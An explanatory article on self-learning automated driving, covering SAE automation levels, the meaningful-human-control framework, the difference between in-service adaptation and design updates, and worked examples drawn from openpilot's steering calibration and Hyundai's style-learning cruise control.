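# Self-learning in automated driving: in-service adaptation, design updates and human control

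## How automated driving works and what human control of it means

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and powered steering and brakes to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Products range from simple systems that hold a set speed behind the car in front to vehicles that carry passengers through a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Developers build much of the software with machine learning, fitting a program to recorded examples instead of writing every rule themselves. After a car is sold, the carmaker can send it new software, and some vehicles also adjust parts of their own behaviour based on what happens on their drives. A car may therefore brake, steer or change lanes differently a year after sale. Whether anyone still controls such a car depends on both the engineering and the definition of control.

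### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard commonly known as J3016. It defines six levels according to who performs the "dynamic driving task" (steering, controlling speed and watching for hazards from moment to moment) and who takes over when the automation reaches its limits.

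| Level | SAE name | Who watches the road | Who steps in at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System |

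The important boundary for human control is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, brakes or accelerates and a human driver must supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, and nobody has to supervise it while it is active. How much a car steers itself is a poor guide to which side of the boundary it is on. Mercedes-Benz plans to bring MB.Drive Assist Pro to selected Californian cities from December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. It drives from point to point but is still driver assistance. Waymo's driverless taxis, which Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* dates to 2020, are Level 4. Nobody had built a Level 5 system as of early 2026.

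SAE International sets the levels by the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the next street. The levels do not cover automatic emergency braking, because it acts only for a moment.

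The levels of automation are not obvious to drivers. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a survey taken before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The researchers expect users to find it even harder to tell Level 3 from hands-off Level 2 systems, some of which start lane changes by themselves. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed describing only three modes to the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. The confusion affects many people. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports industry ministry figures of July 2026 that put the penetration of Level 2 systems in China's passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent.

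The definitions above come from the April 2021 edition, and a new edition seems to be close or already published. The standards bodies have marked the joint international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague in December 2026.

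### The conditions a system is built for

Every level of automation below the highest is limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers designed the system to work. A motorway assistant's domain might be divided roads with clear lane markings and no heavy snow, and a driverless taxi's might be the streets of one city.

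A system's behaviour at the edge of its domain depends on its level. A Level 2 system may start to steer badly, and the driver has to notice. A Level 3 system must detect the edge and prompt the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Serious crashes have happened at these edges. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, attribute past failures of control partly to circumstances outside the domain, and in many cases to drivers who could not take over although the manufacturer and the law expected them to. Because the domain depends partly on software, an update can widen it without any change to the sensors.

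### From camera image to steering command

When an automated car comes up behind a cyclist, with a parked van further ahead, the classical design uses four pieces of software in turn. Perception converts signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects: a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second, and a stationary van 45 metres ahead. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and should give a high probability to the cyclist moving out around the van in about five seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, perhaps slowing the car to stay behind the cyclist until she has passed the van. Control turns that plan into steering angles and brake pressure, many times a second.

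Engineers call this a modular design. Its main advantage is that they can inspect what passes between the parts. If the car hits the cyclist, they can check whether perception failed to detect her, prediction wrongly forecast that she would ride straight on, or the planner left too small a gap, and then repair the part that failed. But each part works only from what the previous one passes on, so if perception passes on only positions and speeds, prediction cannot use the cyclist's glance over her shoulder.

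The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which one neural network, trained as a whole, takes in the sensor data and outputs a path or steering and pedal commands. Anything in the image that helps to predict good driving, including the glance, can then affect the output. But the network may not produce a list of objects that engineers can inspect after a crash, and retraining it to fix one manoeuvre can change others, since the same network handles all of them. Many designs fall in between, such as a single network that also outputs the objects it has detected so that engineers can check them. In either design, the function that turns what the vehicle perceives into driving actions is called the driving policy.

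### What it means for a driving system to learn

Learning has a narrow technical meaning here. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Developers feed it recorded situations $x_i$ together with the outputs they want, $y_i$, such as what a good human driver did in each situation. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

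$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the error on a single example. The standard method reduces $L$ in many small steps, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

An example with one parameter shows how this works. A car steers back towards the middle of its lane by $w$ degrees for every metre it has drifted, and $w$ starts at 2. In one recording, the car was half a metre off and the human driver steered 1.5 degrees. The formula gives 1 degree, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (1 - 1.5) \times 0.5 = -0.5$. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from $w$ raises it to 2.05. The formula now gives 1.025 degrees, and the squared error falls to about 0.226. Real training repeats this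 step over millions of examples and adjusts millions of parameters.

Training accounts for safety, law or comfort only if someone has built them into the examples or the error. A network that trains on drivers who roll through stop signs gets a low error for doing the same. Some developers also train by trial and error in simulation, where a score replaces the human example. Safety, law or comfort then affect training only if someone has built them into the score.

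When training happens matters at least as much as how it happens. In training before release, developers fit the network's parameters on their own computers, test the result and freeze it. The car then runs the frozen network, so driving through many roundabouts does not make it better at them. The company can still collect recordings from many cars, retrain the network centrally and send the new version to all of them, which is called fleet learning. In training in use, the parameters change inside the vehicle as it drives, and no developer reviews each change before it takes effect.

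A release is a numbered version of the driving software. An over-the-air release reaches the car through a wireless connection. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes how Chinese carmakers have grown used to adding features this way month by month. A design update is a change that developers decide on, build, test and release. In-service adaptation is a change that the vehicle makes itself from data it encounters in use. Calvert and colleagues call these "explicit distal updating" and "implicit proximal updating", respectively.

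### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an influential account of who controls a car when its behaviour comes out of training data and nobody may be holding the wheel. It began with a 2015 call by scientists and entrepreneurs for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory, which a team at Delft University of Technology then applied to cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) states the team's core assumption that people and institutions should ultimately stay in control of driving, though not necessarily directly, and so be morally responsible for it. The theory has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

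Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Those reasons include the user's intentions and what the law and other road users require. When an ADS passes a school as the children come out, the reasons favour driving well below the speed limit, and a system that meets the condition slows down without anyone touching a pedal. It does not slow down there on a Sunday when the street is empty. A car that drove slowly everywhere would be slow on both occasions, so its low speed outside the school would not be a response to the children.

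Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave it to society to decide whose reasons count when, for example, the passenger is late and there are children on the pavement. They think nobody should standardise the answer once and for all. They also report the awkward preliminary result that drivers' own intentions do not always match how they drive, and ask why an ADS should have to meet the condition if human drivers fail it.

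Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that they may have to answer morally for what it does. For example, an engineer can meet this condition without ever having sat in the car if she knows that her company's system is poor at detecting stationary lorries at motorway speed and accepts that answering for this weakness is her job.

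The person in the driver's seat may have operational control but fail the knowledge half of tracing. Calvert and colleagues define operational control as the ability to interact with the vehicle's controls, which anyone with both hands on the wheel has. If an overnight release changes how the car deals with merging traffic and the driver has not heard of it, the driver can still brake or steer, but does not know what the car is about to do or when braking will be necessary. A similar lack of knowledge contributed to the crashes of two Boeing MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots were at the controls but did not know that the new automatic system was on board. Faulty sensors and poor design and testing also contributed.

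A system can still meet the tracing condition when its driver does not, since tracing requires only one person and that may be the engineer. But the driver is then badly placed. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame for something they could not control. A crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025 shows how hard it can be to say who is in that position. According to City News Service, a Changan car in assisted mode hit a broken-down lorry in its lane after the driver had kept hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and a family of three died. Investigators mainly blamed over-reliance and distraction. That is fair under the SAE definitions, since the driver's role never ended. For tracing, it also matters whether anyone had made sure the driver knew what the system could miss.

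Some of the Delft researchers have tried to turn tracing into a score. Their table covers four aspects in order: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of one's own moral responsibility. Each person is marked on a six-point scale for each aspect. The table keeps the best mark for each aspect, and the lowest of these is the final score. If the points are numbered 1 to 6, a driver might get 6, 6, 2 and 5. Alone, the driver ends on 2, which seems right for someone who holds the wheel and does not understand the car. Adding an engineer with 6 for understanding the system and 1 for everything else changes the best marks to 6, 6, 6 and 5, which raises the final score to 5. That looks too generous, because the definition requires a person who both understands the system and sees the responsibility as theirs. Here the driver accepts the responsibility,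 but only the engineer understands the system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do describe the table as a compressed version that users can refine.

### Narrower tests, and three questions

Meaningful human control is one of several accounts of control, and its proponents acknowledge that it does not settle how much control a person needs to be rightly held responsible. Regulators mostly use narrower tests, which are easier to check. The road-traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly, and ISO 26262, a safety standard for the car industry, has a similar notion of "controllability". For driver assistance, the usual concern is supervision. Some systems in China used small pulls on the steering wheel to judge whether a driver was attentive. The UN regulation on ADS appears to include a criterion about gaze towards the area relevant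 to the driving task, judging by an amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Global Times reports that China's standard for Levels 3 and 4, in force from July 2027, compares the system itself with a "competent and attentive human driver".

A hand on the wheel is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that the person understands the car. The new UN rules require clear guidance for users on how an ADS works and where its limits lie, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. But guidance describes the vehicle as it was when someone wrote it. A later change can make the car better at responding to children outside a school and still leave its driver with a false picture of what it will do. It therefore makes sense to ask three separate questions about any change, whether a developer made it or the car did. Does the vehicle still respond to the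 right reasons? Does someone understand it and answer for it? Can someone intervene in time?

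## In-service adaptation and design updates compared

Calvert and colleagues treat in-service adaptation and design updates as two separate ways of improving human control, and include both in a diagram of who influences an automated vehicle. The diagram is useful, but the two kinds of change are less distinct than their names suggest.

### Who influences the vehicle

The diagram places influences on a scale of distance from the driving. "Proximal" influences, such as a driver's foot on the brake, act close to the moment of driving. "Distal" influences, such as a law or a design decision, act from further away and over a longer time.

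A connected automated vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. A human driver and the driving software, which Calvert and colleagues call the automated driving control system (ADCS), can both control it. Its designers, government and regulators, and society at large influence it from outside. Society's norms shape laws and policies, and the designers try to build the resulting human reasons into the software. When the vehicle meets other traffic, people judge the result as desirable or undesirable, and a bad result can lead to a change. The designers may act on their own initiative, or public pressure may first prompt a regulator to act, as happened before Tesla made its in-car video games unavailable while the car is moving.

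Calvert and colleagues draw implicit proximal updating as blue circular arrows at the driver and the ADCS. Either can learn from events during operation and so increase meaningful human control. The updating is "implicit" because nobody deliberately applies it. It can build up slowly or follow a single major event. In their example, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and nearly causes a collision. Afterwards, the driver or the ADCS may keep a larger distance under the same conditions, or be more alert.

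Explicit distal updating is shown as an orange arrow entering the vehicle from outside. Someone partly responsible for the vehicle decides that a change is necessary and makes it. The change is usually new software, but the category is wider than design updates and also includes legislation imposed by regulators and training for drivers. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2020) in which drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to give driving their full attention, when the situation required it, as drivers with training specific to automated vehicles.

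Calvert and colleagues also mention the other two combinations of these terms. Explicit proximal updating would be a driver switching on a speed limiter, which they regard as a short-term intervention and part of normal operation. Implicit distal updating would be a change to the road, made for some other reason, that happens to improve control. For instance, a council might repaint faded lane markings for human drivers, and cameras would then find the lane more reliably. Calvert and colleagues leave both out because a vehicle designer cannot rely on either, which is a reasonable basis for a guide for designers but a weaker one for a full list of the ways a car can change after sale.

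### Human reasons plus a buffer

Designers should bring the software's reasons as close as they can to people's. Calvert and colleagues write this goal as a formula:

$$\text{Reasons}_{\text{ADCS}} \rightarrow \text{Reasons}_{\text{Human}} + b$$

The arrow means roughly "should approximate", and $b$ is a safety buffer for any remaining mismatch. The buffer could be extra time for handing over control or a request for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre.

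Nobody can calculate anything with this formula yet, because reasons have no unit and Calvert and colleagues offer no way to measure how far apart the two sets are. The formula makes more sense when applied to one quantity at a time. Suppose a careful driver in dense motorway traffic would stay 1.4 seconds behind the car ahead. A designer who doubts that the software judges traffic as well as that driver might add a buffer of 0.2 seconds and set the gap to 1.6 seconds.

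A buffer has a drawback, because people want to arrive as well as be safe. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, a plain-language version of the same work, describe an automated car stuck behind double-parked cars. Its safety settings forbid it to cross the solid line, so it waits until a traffic management centre gives permission. A larger buffer would not have helped its passengers or the people behind it get what they wanted.

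Calvert and colleagues suggest that buffers could keep a vehicle from drifting out of meaningful human control, but a car that adjusts its own following gap in service can use up the buffer. If the designer sets a gap of 1.6 seconds and the car gradually shortens it to 1.3, the car follows more closely than the careful driver would, even though nobody decided that it should.

### One near-collision, two routes

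Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h with a following gap of 1.2 seconds, or about 33 metres. The car ahead brakes hard, and the automated car only just avoids hitting it. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind has to start braking within 1.2 seconds of the one in front. A gap of 1.6 seconds, or about 44 metres, would give it another 0.4 seconds.

With in-service adaptation, software in the car detects the near-collision and increases the car's following gap from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, perhaps before the trip is over. The developer decided earlier that the car could adjust its gap, and probably set limits, but no person chose 1.6 seconds. The driver may not notice the extra space, and the developer finds out only if the car reports the change. Unless the developer had already tested the whole permitted range, nobody has tested this car at 1.6 seconds.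 Every other car of the model still follows at 1.2 seconds. Somebody can reverse the change only if they know about it and the car still has the old value or a factory setting.

With a design update, the car sends a recording of the event to the developer, whose engineers compare it with many others like it. They choose a gap of 1.6 seconds, test it in simulation and on a track, and send it to all cars of the model in a release. This might take weeks or months, during which the cars keep following at 1.2 seconds. But a team has made the decision and has the test results. The driver may be no better informed, since that depends on whether the release notes mention the gap and whether the driver reads them. To reverse the change, the developer sends out the old value, which will reach some cars late.

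The release is clearly better for tracing, because the developer's team understands the change and can answer for it. It also rests on better evidence. One near-collision is weak evidence for a lasting change, because the car ahead may have braked for a deer, while engineers with a thousand recordings can tell whether the gap was really too short. But this car may have stopped late because its tyres are worn. In that case it needs a longer gap and the other cars don't, so a release that sets the same gap for every car is the wrong remedy.

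The effect on traffic also depends on how many cars lengthen their gap. One car makes almost no difference, but if every car in a lane keeps a longer gap, the lane carries fewer cars. A car 4.5 metres long takes about 0.16 seconds to pass a point at 100 km/h, so each car uses 1.36 seconds of the lane's time with the shorter gap and 1.76 seconds with the longer one. In an idealised full lane, the flow falls from about 2,640 cars an hour to about 2,040, or by 23 per cent. A developer can weigh this loss against the safety benefit before releasing a design update. If thousands of cars instead lengthen their gaps individually after close calls, the effect on traffic is the same, but possibly nobody has made that comparison.

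### Where the distinction blurs

Calvert and colleagues define implicit updating as something that increases meaningful human control, which leaves no name for adaptation that reduces it. Suppose the car shortens its gap to 0.9 seconds because months have passed without a near-collision. The same mechanism that produced the longer gap could be responsible, but their definition would not count this as implicit proximal updating. Explicit updating has the same problem, since they define it as an improvement too. Before Tesla locked its video games, a change had made them playable while the car was moving, which is hard to see as an improvement in control.

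Changes with mixed effects are also hard to classify. The car that moves to 1.6 seconds meets the tracking condition better because it responds better to people's reasons for wanting safety, but tracing gets worse if no person knows about the change. It seems better to define each kind of change by how it comes about, and then examine its effect on control.

Learning from other vehicles creates a second overlap. Calvert and colleagues say that an ADCS may learn on the go from its own experience or from that of others "through wireless communication or updates". Read literally, this puts the 1.6-second release in both categories, because it brings lessons from other cars and arrives as an update. The same problem appears in their plain-language version, where they list wireless software updates under proximal learning, on the ground that this learning happens internally, but a little later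 give software updates after incidents as an example of distal intervention.

A later restatement, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), helps with part of this by tying distal updating to explicit decisions by designers, regulators and similar parties. The release would then be clearly distal. But Calvert still allows a system to learn from past events as part of a collective, without explaining how this differs from a developer's use of fleet data. Calvert also lists driver training under proximal updating in one passage and under explicit distal updating in another.

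The driver and the software also differ in a way that the matching blue arrows don't show. A driver who has had a fright usually knows what she learned from it, and may understand the car better afterwards. When the software learns, the driver's existing knowledge of the car goes out of date. Both can happen at once, as in a General Motors patent application that Calvert and colleagues discuss. It describes a system that would nudge drivers towards better driving while gradually adapting its own actions to the quality of theirs. They comment that people design such a system explicitly, but it learns implicitly.

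Their discussion of self-learning vehicles offers little evidence about cars that learn in use. In the failures they mention, systems misread a crossing truck and an approaching tunnel. They attribute these errors to distorted input and refer to how the systems "were trained", which suggests training before release, and they don't indicate that the cars had changed themselves on the road. They seem at times to use "self-learning" for any system built with machine learning. A frozen network can misread a truck, and every car with the same release may then share the weakness. But this danger comes from training before release, so it has little bearing on whether a car should keep learning afterwards.

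*OEL-AD* (2025), which proposes a driving system that adapts itself to unfamiliar regions, describes most current methods as frozen once deployed. Calvert and colleagues judged full control of a car's motion through self-learning to be "still very far off". Their closest example of learning from driving is a collision-avoidance method by Wang and colleagues (2021), who claim that it keeps the vehicle more stable as its driving experience grows.

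Calvert and colleagues grant that designers install the ability to learn. Every in-service adaptation is therefore partly a design decision. If a developer lets the car choose any gap between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, the developer has in a sense approved a gap of 1.6 seconds, since it falls in a range small enough to test. A developer who lets the car adjust millions of network parameters has approved a learning method but can hardly foresee the driving policy it will produce. In-service adaptation differs from a design update in whether anyone approved the particular change, and this is a matter of degree.

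### Five questions to ask about a change

A more precise way to distinguish in-service adaptation from design updates is to check who approves the particular change, where the computation happens, whether anyone tests the result before a car drives with it, whether all cars share it, and whether someone can undo it.

Whether a change is an in-service adaptation or a design update depends on approval, which also helps identify the person who might satisfy the tracing condition. This distinction is easy to miss. For example, *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, an analysis of European rules for medical devices, uses "adaptive AI" for both systems that update themselves in real time and those that update through periodic retraining. The two can differ greatly in human control because periodic retraining leaves time for a person to examine the new version before anyone relies on it,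 whereas real-time updating usually does not.

Where a software change is computed affects what anyone can examine later. A developer that produces the change on its computers has a copy of the software from before and after. If the car produces the change, the only record may be in the car, where a crash or a reset could destroy it.

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports that participants in an expert workshop proposed real-time certification that would assess software updates as well as hardware. An assessor can apply this to a numbered release because the release stays fixed. If a car changes a little on every trip, the assessor would have to certify the learning method and its limits, or check the car continuously.

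*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022), a medical ethics paper, distinguishes diachronic evolution, or change over time, from synchronic variation, or difference between systems at the same moment. A release that reaches the whole fleet changes the cars over time but keeps them alike. In-service adaptation can also make them differ from each other. After a year, two cars from the same production line might follow the vehicle ahead at 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, so a test of one would be weaker evidence about the other. Sharing changes across the fleet has its own risk, because a mistake in a shared change reaches every car.

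Undoing a change requires an earlier version and someone who can restore it. This is easy for a single stored number but much harder if the car has altered a large network many times and kept no copies.

The table applies the questions to typical versions of four changes: a steering model that the car calibrates from its own motion, a parking route that the driver teaches the car, a map that a server updates automatically from many cars' observations, and a software release with a retrained model. Individual products may differ.

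| Change | Who approves this change? | Where does the computation happen? | Does anyone test it before it drives? | Do all cars share it? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-calibrating steering model | Nobody; the developer approved the method and its limits | In the car | No, though software may reject extreme values | No | Yes, by a reset to factory values |
| Learned parking route | The driver, by saving it | In the car | Not the developer; the driver can watch the first run | No | Yes, the driver deletes it |
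| Automatically updated shared map | Usually nobody for each entry | On a central server | Automatic checks only | Yes, once they download it | Yes, if the operator kept the old map |
| Retrained release | The developer | On the developer's computers | Yes | Yes, once they install it | Yes, by sending out an earlier or corrected version |

The steering model and the retrained release fit the two categories that Calvert and colleagues use. The other two changes look more like the combinations they set aside. A driver who teaches the car a parking route makes an explicit choice from inside the vehicle, but the route may stay in use for years, unlike a speed limiter set for one trip. The shared map comes from outside the vehicle, but nobody may have decided on the particular entry that changes how the car drives.

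Changes to the map also go to the whole fleet without a person approving each one. If the server wrongly records a 50 km/h street as 80 km/h and the automatic checks miss it, many cars could have the error before a person has seen it. An error in the parking route stays in one car. The driver approved that route, but may have taught it on a quiet Sunday without knowing how well the system detects a child behind a parked car.

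## Cars that tune themselves and learn a driver's habits

Cars already on sale adapt in mostly modest ways while in service. Some estimate their own physical properties, such as how sharply they turn for a given steering command. Others copy part of their driver's style, or remember a parking space or a commuting route. They usually do this by adjusting a few numbers or storing a path. The neural network that interprets the camera images stays fixed, and cars that retrain such a network on the road exist mainly in research.

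### Estimating the car's own physics

Openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai, is a good example because its code is public. Owners run it on a small device added to an ordinary car. The company trains the driving network centrally and sends it out in releases, but the software in each car learns how that car's steering behaves.

The network outputs a path, and other software calculates the steering command needed to follow it, which differs from car to car. comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0* say the company had been using average values for each car platform, but these did not suit every car because steering response also depends on tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column. The company therefore added a program that estimates the values for each car during a drive and saves them for the next drive.

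A simplified version shows the principle. Let the steering response $r$ be the sideways acceleration, in metres per second squared, that the car reaches at full steering command. The software starts with an estimate of 2.0, but the owner has fitted different tyres and the true value is now 1.8. Measurements on the road point to 1.8, and at each step the software closes a fifth of the gap:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,(1.8 - r_{\text{old}})$$

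The estimate moves from 2.0 to 1.96, 1.93, 1.90, 1.88 and 1.87, and after ten steps it is 1.82. The software changes the estimate gradually because, if it jumped straight to 1.8, a single bad measurement could then erase everything it had learned from good ones.

Suppose the true value is still 2.0, but a faulty sensor produces measurements that indicate 1.0. Without a limit, the estimate falls to 1.33 in five steps. To reach a sideways acceleration of 0.9 in a gentle bend, the software then gives 68 per cent of full steering command instead of the correct 45 per cent, and the car turns about 50 per cent more sharply than it should. If the developer restricts the estimate to values from 1.8 to 2.2, the command cannot rise above 50 per cent, and the car turns at most 11 per cent too sharply.

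The limit caps the damage from a fault but doesn't detect it. If the software limits each new estimate before blending it in, as openpilot does, the car with the faulty sensor also goes to 1.96, 1.93 and 1.90, like the car with new tyres. But if a car's true response has fallen to 1.6, the limit stops its estimate from going below 1.8, so the car turns too little and has to correct itself in the bend.

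The real program ignores most of the measurements from a drive. In the code from about 2024, it uses a measurement only if openpilot has been steering for at least two seconds, the driver is not turning the wheel, the car is going faster than 54 km/h and the bend is gentle. It subtracts the effect of a banked road, then sorts the measurements into eight groups, from moderate left to moderate right steering. It does not change the learned values until every group has enough measurements and the total reaches 4,000. At 20 measurements a second, that takes at least three minutes and 20 seconds of suitable driving. Without the groups, all 4,000 could come from a long, nearly straight motorway, which would reveal little about bends. The slope of a line through the measurements gives the steering response, and the scatter around the line gives the friction in the steering.

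Another program, published as *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, estimates two more properties: the steering ratio and the stiffness of the tyres.

| Learned value | What it describes | Permitted range | Does the car keep it for the next drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering response | Sideways acceleration for a given steering command | Within 30 per cent of the preset value | Yes |
| Friction | Resistance in the steering | Within 50 per cent of the preset value | Yes |
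| Steering ratio | Degrees at the steering wheel for each degree at the road wheels | Half to twice the preset value | Yes |
| Tyre stiffness | How strongly the tyres resist slipping sideways | A fifth to five times the preset value | No |

These ranges are much wider than the one in the example. With a preset steering response of 2.0, 30 per cent either way allows values from 1.4 to 2.6, so a bad estimate could make the car turn up to 43 per cent too sharply until it detects and corrects the error. When an estimate falls outside its range, the software trims steering response and friction to the nearest permitted value, but marks steering ratio and tyre stiffness as invalid.

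The program resets its estimate of tyre stiffness at the start of every drive. According to a comment in the code, a wet road can lower the estimate, which would then be too low on the next drive, and the programmers had no way to detect this. The program does save part of the steering offset, which is the angle that the sensor reports when the car is going straight. It splits the offset into a slow part, for lasting causes such as poor wheel alignment, and a fast part, for passing causes such as a banked bend, and saves only the slow part.

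Releases can also erase what a car has learned. Openpilot restores the saved steering response only if the car model, the preset values and a version number in the code all match. By raising that number in a release, a developer can return every car that installs it to the preset value without knowing what each had learned. The cars then start learning again.

### Learning the steering delay

Steering also takes time to act. If the software assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds when the real delay is 0.4, a car travelling at 100 km/h will start each turn 5.6 metres late. The software may then detect that the car has not turned enough and steer further, so the car overshoots when both commands take effect. According to *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023), such lag often leads to oscillation and can make the steering unstable.

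The delay varies even between cars of the same model, so comma.ai wrote a program that learns it. In *openpilot 0.9.9*, the program ran in shadow mode, meaning it calculated a delay for each car but the car did not use it. The company examined the data, found that the values settled reliably in different cars, and let cars use them in the next release, *openpilot 0.10*. This design update authorised an in-service adaptation. The order seems sensible because the developer had evidence about the learning method before any car steered by it.

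The learned values depend on each other. To estimate the steering response, the software must match each command with the acceleration it caused, which requires the right delay. An error in the delay can therefore distort the estimated steering response, possibly while both values remain within their permitted ranges. A release in 2026 added a test that makes such errors easier to find. On a straight, level road, the car makes a fixed set of small swerves at 20 and 30 mph, and the owner gets a report that compares the commands with what the car did.

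Other developers calibrate steering in similar ways. Autoware Foundation's *Steer Offset Estimator* describes open-source software that estimates the steering offset remaining after the calibration stored in the vehicle's files. NVIDIA estimates the offset from gradual lane changes at more than 36 km/h. To check its method, the company took a reference value from several hours of driving and tested whether short stretches produced the same value.

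For human control, this is probably the least worrying form of in-service adaptation. The car carries out the same plan more accurately, so it responds to the same reasons as before, and the driver has little need to know that a friction value has changed. The exception is a correction that hides a fault. A car with poor wheel alignment pulls to one side, and a driver who feels this takes it to a garage. If the software learns the offset and steers against it, the driver may feel nothing while the tyres wear out. A developer could address this with a warning when a learned value gets close to its limit.

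### Copying a driver's style

In October 2019 Hyundai announced a version of adaptive cruise control that learns the driver's habits. Ordinary adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars, and the driver chooses from a few following distances. According to GoAuto's *Hyundai brings AI to adaptive cruise control* (2019), the new system's front camera and radar constantly send the car's central computer data on how far the driver stays from the car in front, how hard they accelerate and how quickly they respond to changing conditions.

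The computer uses the data to build a pattern of the driver's following distance, acceleration and responsiveness. It also takes account of speed and driving conditions, according to Autocar Professional's *Hyundai develops world’s first machine learning-based smart cruise control tech* (2019), so it can follow closely in slow traffic and hang back on the motorway if the driver does. It updates the pattern as the driver's habits change. It does not adjust steering, lane choice or the detection of other vehicles. Hyundai said that the system would achieve "Level 2.5" together with its motorway assistant. SAE International has no such level, and the combination is still driver assistance.

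The group's cars now have the feature. According to Hyundai's *SCC Settings*, from a 2026 owner's manual, the learned style controls the same three quantities, which the driver can instead set by hand. Hyundai adds that the driver is always responsible for checking the speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. The settings screen in *Driver Assistance*, from Hyundai's luxury brand Genesis, includes an item that displays what the car has learned. The driver of a 2025 Genesis GV70 can then change distance, acceleration and reaction speed with plus and minus buttons, as Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings* shows.

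This is much better than hidden learning because the driver can see the result and reject it, but drivers can still get confused. In the version that Kia's *Based on Driving Style* describes, pressing the following-distance button while the learned style is active switches the car to its standard drive-mode settings, so a driver who only wanted a slightly longer gap might also get different acceleration. Holding the button down switches the car back to the learned style.

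### Whose reasons a personalised car follows

Under the tracking condition, a car should respond to its user's intentions, the law and the needs of other road users. A driver's habits are evidence only of the user's intentions, and weak evidence at that. Someone who drives 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead every morning may be late for work or may never have thought about the gap, and the people in the car ahead would presumably prefer a longer one.

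The car can copy many habits without conflict, such as pulling away gently from traffic lights. When a habit is dangerous, the developer has to overrule it. Hyundai's system is programmed to avoid learning unsafe patterns, according to TaaS Technology Magazine's *Hyundai develops Machine Learning based Smart Cruise Control (SCC-ML) Technology* (2019). A developer could do this in at least two ways. Suppose a driver follows at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8 seconds on five occasions, and the developer regards anything under 1.0 as unsafe. If the car averages all five and then applies the 1.0-second minimum, it follows at 1.1 seconds. If it discards the three unsafe occasions first, it follows at 1.55 seconds. The second method copies only her safer driving, which seems closer to what a careful driver would want, although she may complain that the car does not drive like her.

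Unlawful habits are harder to handle with a minimum or maximum. No permitted range can make it acceptable to roll through stop signs, so a car should not learn how its driver behaves at them. Hyundai's system avoids most of this problem because it learns only three quantities. But following too closely is an offence in many countries, so the minimum following distance must also meet the legal requirement.

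Copying a driver's habits can be unsafe even when the driver is good. An experienced driver who keeps a short gap may look through the windows of the car ahead, see brake lights further up the road and ease off early. A car that copies her gap may not have this skill, and without it the car takes more risk than she does.

It is also doubtful that people want a car that copies their own driving. Basu, Yang, Hungerman and colleagues (2017) tested this in a small simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* Participants first drove themselves, and later judged an automated car that drove in their own style and in more aggressive and more defensive ones. They tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, although they usually drove more aggressively than that. Their preferences also depended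 on the situation, so a single setting from cautious to bold would not have captured them.

People in a simulator cannot get hurt or miss a real appointment, so I would not rely much on exactly how defensive a car they chose.

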